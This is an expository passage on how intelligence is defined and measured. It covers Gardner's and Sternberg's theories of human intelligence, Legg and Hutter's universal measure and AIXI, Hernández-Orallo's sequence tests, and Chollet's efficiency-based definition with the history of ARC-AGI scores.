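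In 1983, Gardner wrote that his theory of multiple intelligences would deserve rejection if a rival better explained the most significant human intellectual activities, and that his approach would need rethinking if the evidence from brain damage and from other cultures proved fundamentally flawed. He added that this would disappoint him less than having proposed a theory that nothing could refute. These conditions are honest but loose, since people can argue indefinitely about which activities are significant and which explanation is better.

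Researchers could check Gardner's theory more definitely by using his criterion about test scores. They would build several intelligence-fair tests of each ability and see whether two tests of musical skill correlate much more strongly with each other than with tests of movement or social skill. If they did not, it would be hard to keep calling music a separate intelligence. Finding such clusters would fit Gardner's theory but would not rule out g, because the CHC model also predicts them. To show that g was a mistake, Gardner would need correlations between the clusters that were close to zero.

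Gardner and Moran agree that somebody could develop such tests, but Gardner has chosen to stay out of testing because it is expensive and he worries that it would lead people to label a child "music smart" or "interpersonally stupid". In a more recent note, *Addressing Critics of MI Theory*, he dismisses the idea that only a short test can measure a person's intellect. His critics can reject that idea too and still ask why the scores correlate.

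Gardner could have answered them without giving up separate intelligences. In 1983 he guessed that attention would work much the same way across all the intelligences, and according to process overlap theory, shared attentional processes are enough to produce a positive manifold. His intelligences might therefore be separate systems in the brain and still produce positively correlated scores.

Gardner's theory covers only skills that are universal among humans. He says that rats, birds and computers have other kinds of capacity. Several of his criteria would make little sense for a computer program, which has no childhood and no evolutionary ancestors.

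### Sternberg's three abilities

Sternberg divided intelligence by what people do with a problem, not by the problem's subject. In his triarchic (three-part) theory of 1985, people use creative ability to come up with ideas, analytical ability to judge whether the ideas are good, and practical ability to carry them out and persuade others of their value. A composer and an engineer would each need all three. Sternberg complains that conventional views favour people with good memories and analytical skills, so others with the talents to succeed in life may be labelled unintelligent. He later renamed his account the theory of successful intelligence and added wisdom, which he understands as ensuring that one's abilities serve a common good.

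Sternberg has been much more willing than Gardner to use tests to settle whether there are several separate intelligences. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues accept that conventional intelligence tests predict performance to some degree in many situations, and they do not want to replace them with practical tests.

His best-known experiment is the Rainbow Project. The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American college admissions test, funded the first phase. *The Rainbow Project* (2006) describes an attempt to improve on the SAT by adding tests of analytical, practical and creative skills. Students wrote captions for cartoons and, as the *Sun Journal* reported, stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers" and "35,381". Adding the new scores to SAT results and high-school grades substantially improved the prediction of first-year college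 grades, and differences between ethnic groups were smaller than on the SAT.

That result is useful to an admissions office, but it does not establish that creative or practical intelligence is separate from g. Writing a story about an octopus's shoes also takes fluency and some willingness to make an effort, and both help with first-year essays. The comparison also favours the new tests unless researchers correct for range restriction, because colleges had already chosen many of their students partly by SAT score but not by the new tests.

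*WICS*, a later paper by Sternberg and colleagues, also covers the Kaleidoscope Project, in which a university used similar measures in actual admissions. The students it admitted for these wider skills did as well academically as the others, though the university might have got the same result by looking for applicants who worked hard.

### Gottfredson's critique

Three years before the Rainbow results appeared, Linda Gottfredson, an American psychologist and defender of g, attacked the earlier evidence for practical intelligence in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003). She examined a 2000 book in which Sternberg and colleagues claimed that a general factor of practical intelligence exists, is distinct from g, and predicts success in life at least as well as g does.

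Much of the evidence came from tests of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up on the job without being taught. Gottfredson counted only a small set of studies, most of them poorly documented, covering five occupations. She accused Sternberg and his colleagues of reporting results selectively and ignoring evidence against them, and concluded that these studies could not have displaced g, whatever their results. Sternberg replied in the same issue of the journal, and she answered him there.

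Her conclusion about the five occupations seems right. If managers who know more about the unwritten rules of management are more successful, they may simply have more experience. Even if they don't, the result concerns only management, and a *general* practical intelligence should also help the same people learn the unwritten rules of farming or nursing. To look for such an ability, researchers would have to test the same people in several unrelated fields and check whether their scores still correlated after allowing for g.

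Riot IQ, a company that sells an intelligence test, goes further, citing Gottfredson's argument that nobody could refute the theory because it requires practical intelligence to be both specific to a context and general across contexts. That argument is too strong. A person's vocabulary belongs to particular languages, but the ability to learn words may be general, and practical intelligence could work the same way. Riot IQ's better point is that factor analyses of Sternberg's data often find g and no separate practical factor.

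### Adaptive intelligence

Sternberg has since moved further from the idea of a fixed ability that a test can measure. In *Context sensitive cognitive and educational testing* (2017), he starts from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment, and recommends testing the knowledge and skills that people need in their own surroundings. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he argues that intelligence is an interaction between a person, a task and a situation, rather than a personal trait.

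Treating intelligence as several separate abilities fits the fact that someone can trade shrewdly in a market but struggle in a classroom. It also makes people harder to compare, because a person no longer has a single level of intelligence. Psychologists could still average her performance over many tasks and situations, but they would have to decide which ones to include, and the average might look a lot like an IQ score. Requiring wisdom raises a different problem, because an ingenious fraudster does not serve the common good, but most people would still call him intelligent.

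### Facts and words

Sternberg's dispute with Gottfredson is mainly about facts. If both agreed to write "practical ability" instead of "practical intelligence", they would still disagree about whether a general practical ability exists and what it predicts. Gottfredson has the stronger case so far. It is less settled whether creative tests measure something important that g leaves out, and the Rainbow result is a reason for further research.

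Much more of Gardner's dispute with defenders of g is about the word "intelligence". They accept that some people are exceptionally musical and that a great violinist may have an ordinary IQ, but they don't call musical ability an intelligence. The remaining disagreement is factual. Gardner holds that abilities such as language, mathematics and spatial thinking are largely independent of one another, and Visser's results are evidence against this.

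Gardner wrote in 1983 that the word "intelligence" was not very important, and offered "intellectual competences" as one of several substitutes. By 2011 he was quite confident that a book called *Seven Talents* would not have received the same attention. Calling an ability an intelligence doesn't change which other abilities it correlates with, but it can affect which children get help or praise. Some American programmes for gifted children admit those with an IQ above 130. Whether they should also admit a talented violinist with an IQ of 110 depends on the purpose of the programme, not on how musical ability correlates with g.

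## Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Gardner described human intelligences, and an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that would work for any person, animal or machine and would not depend on who else had taken the test. *Universal Intelligence* starts from their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defines each part mathematically. Writers on AI risk often use the informal definition alone, but most of the difficulties appear only in the formula.

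### From the definition to a formula

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter used rewards to indicate the goal, as animal trainers do, because building a goal into each agent would have limited it to that one goal, and they could not assume that every agent would understand instructions.

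Their example is a guessing game. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is correct and otherwise gets nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action.

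With two fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, because two of the four equally likely results have exactly one head. Guessing none wins a quarter of the time, and so does guessing two. An agent that always guesses one head therefore does as well as possible. If the coins are heavily biased, always guessing none or always guessing two may be better, and an intelligent agent would work this out after some rounds and switch.

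V is the total reward an agent can expect in one environment. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how long the game lasts. An agent that earns 0.9 a round from the start has 90 after 100 rounds, while one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round has 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead, by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a time limit by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The coin game qualifies if its rewards shrink, with the first worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. Always guessing one head then gives a V of 0.5, and always guessing none gives 0.25.

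Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they could not all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward this preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

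Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, whereas a long string of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. K does not measure difficulty, because an environment can behave in very intricate ways and still be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

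Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K). The universal measure is the sum of an agent's expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, Σ means summing over all the environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess has only a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation beats them both. One that remembers two steps can also learn to alternate between actions, and one that plans two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide to get the ride down. Legg and Hutter did not know where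 a person would rank, but they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already devised, has the highest possible score because the score is exactly what it maximises. It starts by giving each computable environment a probability according to its weight, and updates these probabilities as it receives observations. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments. No computer can run AIXI, because calculating K exactly is impossible.

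### How the reference machine changes the ranking

K depends on the reference machine. A coin game takes only a short program in a language with a built-in command for tossing coins, but it may take a long one in another language. The table shows how much this can matter for two agents, A and B, in three environments.

| Environment | K (weight) on the first machine | K (weight) on the second machine | A's reward | B's reward |
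|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 (0.25) | 10 (0.001) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 5 (0.031) | 2 (0.25) | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 10 (0.001) | 5 (0.031) | 0 | 1 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.25 and B about 0.03. On the second, A scores about 0.001 and B about 0.28, although neither agent behaves any differently.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the score, because the score uses K as an exponent. The largest change in K in the table is 8 bits, which changes the weight by a factor of 256. Mathematicians often treat the choice as unimportant because switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run programs written for the other. But most interpreters are much longer than 8 bits, so this limit allows much larger changes in weight.

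Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased without restrictions on which machines are allowed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a much stronger result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any agent a computer can run, however stupid, one can choose a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. A suitable choice can also put AIXI's score as close to the minimum as one likes, provided that AIXI and the measure use different machines.

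The simplest way to do this uses an environment in which the first action determines all future reward. Going left leads to "heaven", with full reward for ever, and going right leads to "hell", with none. Leike and Hutter count all the programs that produce an environment, not just the shortest, so they can construct a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. An agent that goes left then scores more than 0.999, and one that goes right scores less than 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. If AIXI, calculated with some other machine, would go right, it scores near the bottom. If it would go left, they can swap heaven and hell to get the same result.

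### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction makes AIXI itself behave stupidly. They start with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They then define a rigged environment that works like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent keeps to the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which the rigged environment outweighs the usual mixture by, say, 100 to 1.

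An AIXI that uses this machine starts out about 99 per cent certain that breaking the rule means no more reward. The other 1 per cent can add at most 0.01 to the expected reward from breaking it, so AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 reward from doing so. It never gets evidence that the threat is empty, because the rigged environment and the usual mixture look the same to an agent that never breaks the rule. Leike and Hutter call these starting probabilities a "dogmatic prior".

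Suppose that AIXI has to predict a sequence of ones and zeros, and its dogmatic prior keeps it following a rule that gets only every third one right. AIXI will keep getting a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment, and gives the dogmatic prior as a notable reason it may not.

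Whether AIXI learns to act well therefore depends on its prior, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. Other agents' scores also depend on the choice of prior. On the rigged machine, AIXI has the top score by definition. It does nothing for as long as the rewards make much difference to the score, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as well. On an ordinary machine, the same AIXI scores about as badly as the agent that does nothing.

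Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence. Their proof shows that some reference machines give silly rankings and that nothing in the definition excludes those machines. It does not show that ordinary reference machines give silly rankings, but it is enough to undermine the claim to an absolute scale. The formula has the exactness Carnap wanted only after somebody has chosen the reference machine.

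### The search for a natural machine

One reply is to choose a natural machine and ignore rigged ones. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats their idea of choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle the choice by convention, but it would not explain why the environments given most weight under that machine matter most for intelligence.

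Markus Müller looked for a less arbitrary answer in 2010. He considered how long a program each machine needs to imitate every other, hoping these lengths would define a stable set of probabilities over machines, but no such set exists. Another idea is to admit only machines that can imitate a standard one with a short program. The rigged machine above would pass easily, because with odds of 100 to 1 it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Requiring a short program in the other direction too would exclude more machines, but somebody would still have to choose the standard one.

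A more promising restriction is to treat rewards and punishments alike. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity make the intelligence score symmetric too. If every environment has an equally simple counterpart with the rewards reversed, the heaven-and-hell trick stops working, because an agent loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Many machines still meet this restriction, and some of them will make one family of games much shorter to describe than another.

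In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Scores would then better indicate how agents would cope with real problems. They would also depend on which features of the world the designer included, a problem close to deciding what to put in an IQ test.

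Legg and Hutter now make more modest use of the measure. They contributed to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), which uses the score to ground discussion of superintelligence formally and describes this use as "not literal". The report accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It also suggests that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and either change would make the measure less universal.

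### What the score counts

Even with an agreed machine, the measure depends heavily on simple environments. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the few that don't. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Running a shop or treating a patient would take far more to describe, so being good at either would add almost nothing to the score directly. Legg and Hutter would expect an agent that learns well in simple environments to learn well elsewhere, but this needs testing because the formula does not guarantee it.

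Alexander instead proposes an election in which each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. This avoids a built-in preference for simple environments. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting system with finitely many voters that meets a few reasonable conditions must have a dictator. Systems that meet the conditions without a dictator exist when there are infinitely many voters, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can give a concrete example of one, so the election can't be used to compare real agents.

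Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that simple environments deserve any extra weight. They object that "simplicity" is vague and say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They argue that science finds simplicity and complexity together, as in planets made up of elementary particles and nations made up of individual people.

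The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, because K defines simplicity precisely after a reference machine is chosen. The complaint about likelihood is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights, since equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments, but they don't need these particular weights. Dominitz and Manski also cite a recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which holds that simple hypotheses are a good means of learning from limited data, whether or not the truth is simple. That would justify an agent's preference for simple hypotheses, but not a test made up mostly of simple problems.

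Legg and Hutter argue in defence that intelligence means choosing what the evidence supports, even when that choice turns out badly. In one of their examples, a questioner points to a series of $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes and nothing for answering no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say yes, but this time the questioner will shoot anyone who gives that answer, which the player doesn't know. A dim player who says no survives by luck. The example is a good reason not to judge intelligence by a single outcome, but it doesn't settle how much weight simple environments should have.

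Treating goals as rewards causes a different problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the measure is defined only for agents that value the rewards their environment gives them. A crow that isn't hungry, or a program built to pursue another goal, may score badly because it isn't seeking the reward. Legg and Hutter recognised that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret what happens and reward the agent, but they put the rewards in the environment for convenience. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of goals. The extension describes the best behaviour for an agent with a given goal, but leaves open how to compare agents with different goals.

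The measure also ignores how an agent gets its results. An impossibly large table of stored answers could score almost as well as AIXI. Legg and Hutter accept this because such a machine would still solve a huge range of problems. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. The AI researcher Pei Wang, by contrast, makes coping with too little knowledge and computing power part of his definition. François Chollet's definition, like Legg and Hutter's, uses program length, but it measures how efficiently a system learns.

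### Practical approximations

No program can calculate the universal measure exactly. To find K, it would have to identify the shortest program that works, and there may be no way to tell whether some of the shorter candidates will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, and that a definition can be useful without being a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

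Legg and Veness turned the definition into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine ran BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction they added for producing random symbols. They used randomly generated programs as environments. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so shorter programs come up more often and the test does not need to calculate K. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

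In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. A simple agent that tracked only the average reward for each action beat random behaviour, standard learning algorithms beat the simple agent, and a scaled-down approximation of AIXI came first. The approximation did worse in shorter runs because it learned slowly. Small changes to the machine, such as using more symbols or swapping the order of observation and reward, made little difference.

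This is some evidence that an ordinary machine gives sensible rankings, but Legg and Veness tried only one machine and variations on it. They also knew in advance which agents ought to win, whereas researchers comparing a crow with a language model would not. About 60 per cent of the programs had more than ten symbols, so the environments were not all trivial, and many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. But incomprehensible environments are not necessarily good tests of intelligence. In a related test by other researchers, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, the ranking reflected the choice of environments.

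José Hernández-Orallo has taken another approach since the 1990s with his C-test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences of letters, such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer here is g because two alphabetical patterns alternate. He rated the difficulty of each item using Leonid Levin's version of complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This version is computable because programs that run for too long can be ruled out. Legg and Veness object that a test without interaction leaves out exploration, an important part of their measure.

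The latest version uses language models as reference machines. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, rates a sequence's difficulty by how much of a hint a small model needs to continue it correctly and how much text the model must then generate. An item might list the first letters of the chemical symbols in order: H, H, L, B, B, C. The score of a tested model is the difficulty at which it gets half the items right, so easy items do not dominate as they do in Legg and Hutter's sum.

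Hernández-Orallo gave 51 of these items to twelve language models. Success rates fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The small model Qwen3-14B could rate items that were too hard for much stronger models, because the test's software starts from the rule and only has to check that a hint works. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, would be expected to solve fewer than a third of items above 190 bits, and the hardest item was rated at 380 bits.

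The results also give a rare practical check on how much the reference machine matters. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, GPT-5.6 Sol had a clear lead. With Phi-4, another small model, it was almost level with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, while the two weakest models stayed far behind. Switching machines changed the order of close competitors but did not put a weak model above a strong one. This is only partly reassuring, because both machines had learned from human text and are much more alike than two arbitrary computers. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and that Western culture dominates them. Someone who is excellent at finding patterns but has never seen the periodic table could fail the item about chemical symbols.

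## Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns new skills

Prior knowledge can raise a score on many tests besides Hernández-Orallo's. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, started from this kind of problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a machine to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, says in *ARC-AGI Series* that developers can "buy" skill this way. For example, a program can become superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself and still be unable to play draughts.

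Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The psychologist H. Woodrow, quoted by Chen, had earlier defined it similarly as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Chollet went further by trying to separate what a system learns from what it already knew and from what was evident from its training examples.

### The formula

For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is:

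score = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three quantities are shares of the information in a solution to the task. Chollet measures the total information as the length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of the shortest program that performs the task at the required level.

Priors are the share of this information that the system has before it starts to learn the task. Experience is the share it receives while learning, not counting anything it already knew. Seeing an example again therefore adds no experience if the system took in everything useful the first time.

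Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's priors with the simplest program that does perfectly in training. Take a learner driver who practises only on dry roads. If the test is also on dry roads, the simplest way of driving that worked during practice will work again, so the generalization difficulty is 0. If the test is on ice, the difficulty is higher because the driver has to go beyond what they practised.

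The table applies the formula to one task. The slow and fast learners both reach full skill, so they would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. Under the formula, the fast learner scores 2.5 times as much because it needed only a quarter of the experience.

| Learner | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
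| Fast learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Fast learner with a hint beforehand | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

Chollet calculates a general score by multiplying the result on each task by a weight for the task's value, then averaging over a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope. Results also depend on how a system is taught, so the full formula covers the different courses of training it might get and gives more weight to the likelier ones.

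### Knowledge and expertise

The hint in the table lowers the fast learner's score from 2.5 to 0.75, although the learner learns just as much from experience as before. Some reduction is reasonable, because solving a problem is less impressive after a hint. But the formula counts priors twice. They raise the denominator, which alone would lower the score to 1.25, and they also reduce the generalization difficulty in the numerator.

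Chollet included priors in the difficulty because he wanted a system to get credit only for coping with situations that neither it nor its developers had anticipated. If a programmer has foreseen the icy road and written instructions for it, the car is not generalizing when it follows them. That explains why priors belong in the numerator, but not why the formula should also divide by them. Counting priors twice doesn't change how learners with equal priors rank against each other, but it could decide the ranking between a person and a language model, whose priors are very different.

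An expert who already has the whole solution scores zero, because there is nothing left to generalize. This is far from ordinary use, in which most people would take a surgeon's skill at a difficult operation as a sign of intelligence, even if she has done it a thousand times. For Chollet, intelligence is a process and skill is only its output, so the surgeon's intelligence would show in how she learned the operation or how she coped with an unfamiliar one.

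Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's model, Valiant asked what real phenomenon it was supposed to capture, since no model was likely to match everything people mean by "intelligence".

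Chollet's definition probably best matches fluid reasoning, the ability in the CHC model to solve unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize says that it tests fluid intelligence and leaves out accumulated knowledge. The definition is then a good account of one broad human ability, but psychologists who include acquired knowledge in intelligence have no reason to accept it as an account of all intelligence.

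Chen has a different worry about how the definition fits ordinary use. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. That doesn't clearly follow, because the formula takes account of experience as well as results. Children become fluent in a language after years of hearing it, and all the useful information in what they hear counts as experience.

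Chen also objects that Chollet's definition would make AI systems far more intelligent than people, because they can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of data points. But recalling stored examples has a generalization difficulty of zero, so it adds nothing to a system's score under Chollet's formula.

His point about learning curves is stronger. One student may learn fast at first and slow down after reaching 90 per cent, while another starts slowly and then overtakes the first. Which student learns more efficiently depends on the skill level we choose as the target.

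### Who chooses the tasks?

People also have to choose which tasks are in the scope and how much value each one has. A scope full of spatial puzzles would favour different systems from one full of conversations. Chollet accepts this, and argues that all intelligence is relative to a scope. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. One method can therefore be better than another only for some range of problems.

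Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but much worse at finding a long one, although the two problems look almost the same. He therefore recommends measuring machines against human intelligence, on tasks that matter to people. Chen replies that this makes the definition anthropocentric.

The theorem supports only part of Chollet's conclusion. It gives every possible problem equal weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern to find. To call one system more intelligent than another, we must therefore favour some problems, but the theorem doesn't require these to be human ones. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments instead. By choosing a reference machine, they also choose which problems count, though less openly than Chollet does.

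A drawback of his definition is that it does not give a common scale for people, crows and machines. A biologist could compare crows with one another over a scope of tasks that matter to crows, but a crow's score would not mean the same thing as a person's score over a scope of human tasks. Testing both on the human tasks would mostly show that crows are not suited to them.

### A formula that nobody can calculate

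Chollet's quantities are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate. Gurevich adds that no program can even guarantee an estimate within a fixed distance of the right answer. Changing the programming language can also alter the quantities drastically, because they are ratios.

In his example, the part of the solution still missing after training has a length of 1 and the whole solution has a length of 100, so the generalization difficulty is 0.01. If every program were a million symbols longer in another programming language, the ratio would be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, and the same trivially easy task would have nearly the highest possible difficulty.

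A language that adds a million symbols to everything is an unnatural choice, and Gurevich agrees that researchers could in principle choose one sensible language and use it throughout. He also points out that Chollet proves no theorems with the formula, and he does not think the mathematics is important to the approach. The formula makes more sense as advice to test designers to control what test-takers already know, give them few examples, and use tasks they could not have practised. Chollet tried to follow this advice in a test he published with the definition.

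### The grid puzzles

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the left-hand grid into the right-hand one. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to fill every closed outline with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing the whole answer cell by cell. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten colours.

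The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about age four. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things act with a purpose, along with simple counting and basic geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles contain no text, because English would favor people who speak it and machines trained on it.

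*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles in the original set scored 97 and 98 per cent. Developers never see these puzzles, and every puzzle has its own rule, so a machine cannot memorise the answers.

The score, however, is the percentage of puzzles solved, and nobody measures the system's priors or experience. A high score is evidence of efficient learning only if the system started with roughly the knowledge of a small child, and much of the later argument is about whether that is true.

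### How scores rose

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | about 20% | – |
| Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | – |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, with the most computing power | 88% | – |
| November 2025 | Winner of the 2025 competition | – | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

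The 2020 winner used brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand, such as rotating a shape, until one fitted the examples. Chollet did not regard this as progress towards general intelligence, but it revealed a flaw in the test, because a machine could solve some of the puzzles without anything he would call learning.

Language models, meanwhile, did badly for years, although they were getting much better at nearly everything else. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains this by saying that models which answer straight away can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. The low scores were the best support Chollet's distinction ever had, because they showed that models could gain a great deal of skill without getting better at simple puzzles they had not seen before.

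In 2024 the best score in the competition rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, partly because entrants began to briefly retrain their models on each puzzle's examples before answering. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) still called the test the most important unsolved benchmark in AI, because it measured generalization to new tasks, "the essence of intelligence".

The preview of o3, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, reached 88 per cent shortly afterwards. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), this score cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, and a score of 76 per cent cost about $200 per puzzle. A version that OpenAI later released scored 53 per cent. People take about half a minute over a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

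Chollet's team concluded that reasoning models had some fluid intelligence, which earlier language models had lacked. But the models' costs are a problem for a definition based on efficiency, because Chollet's formula counts the information a learner uses and not the computing power. If o3 got the same information from each puzzle in both runs, the $20,000 run counts as more intelligent because it solved more puzzles, even though it cost a hundred times as much.

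### ARC-AGI-2 and the question of practice

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, its designers kept the format and the core knowledge but chose puzzles that brute-force search was less likely to solve. Many require several steps, or a rule that depends on what a symbol stands for elsewhere in the grid. People spend about five minutes on each one.

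The winner of that year's competition solved 24 per cent of the puzzles at 20 cents each. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6 per cent at $2.20 each. A company called Poetiq scored higher by building a harness, software that made a model repeatedly check and improve its answers. With it, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31 to 54 per cent, and its cost rose from 81 cents to $31 a puzzle.

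The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described the rising scores as a typical result of offering a million-dollar prize for a high score, and argued that companies had built specialised puzzle-solvers instead of general intelligence. That is a fair description of some harnesses, but it fits less well when general-purpose models score highly without one.

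Whether machines had caught up with people depended on which people they were compared with. ARC Prize's human score of 100 per cent means that each puzzle was solved by at least two testers, not that a typical tester solved them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the typical person at around 50 per cent, and suggests that the selection rule let in puzzles that were too hard. The arithmetic supports this, since a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve will still have at least two solvers in a panel of nine about 26 per cent of the time. By late 2026 the best models were therefore far ahead of the average tester, and anyone who still thought people more intelligent had to base their case on efficiency.

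Chollet and colleagues had made that argument in January 2026. They believed that developers had trained their models, by accident or on purpose, on large numbers of similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful attempts, millions of times over. The private puzzles would still be new to the model, but only slightly different from ones it had practised.

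Their evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the testers had not told Gemini which number stood for which colour, or that the puzzles came from ARC. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless used ARC's colour scheme, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

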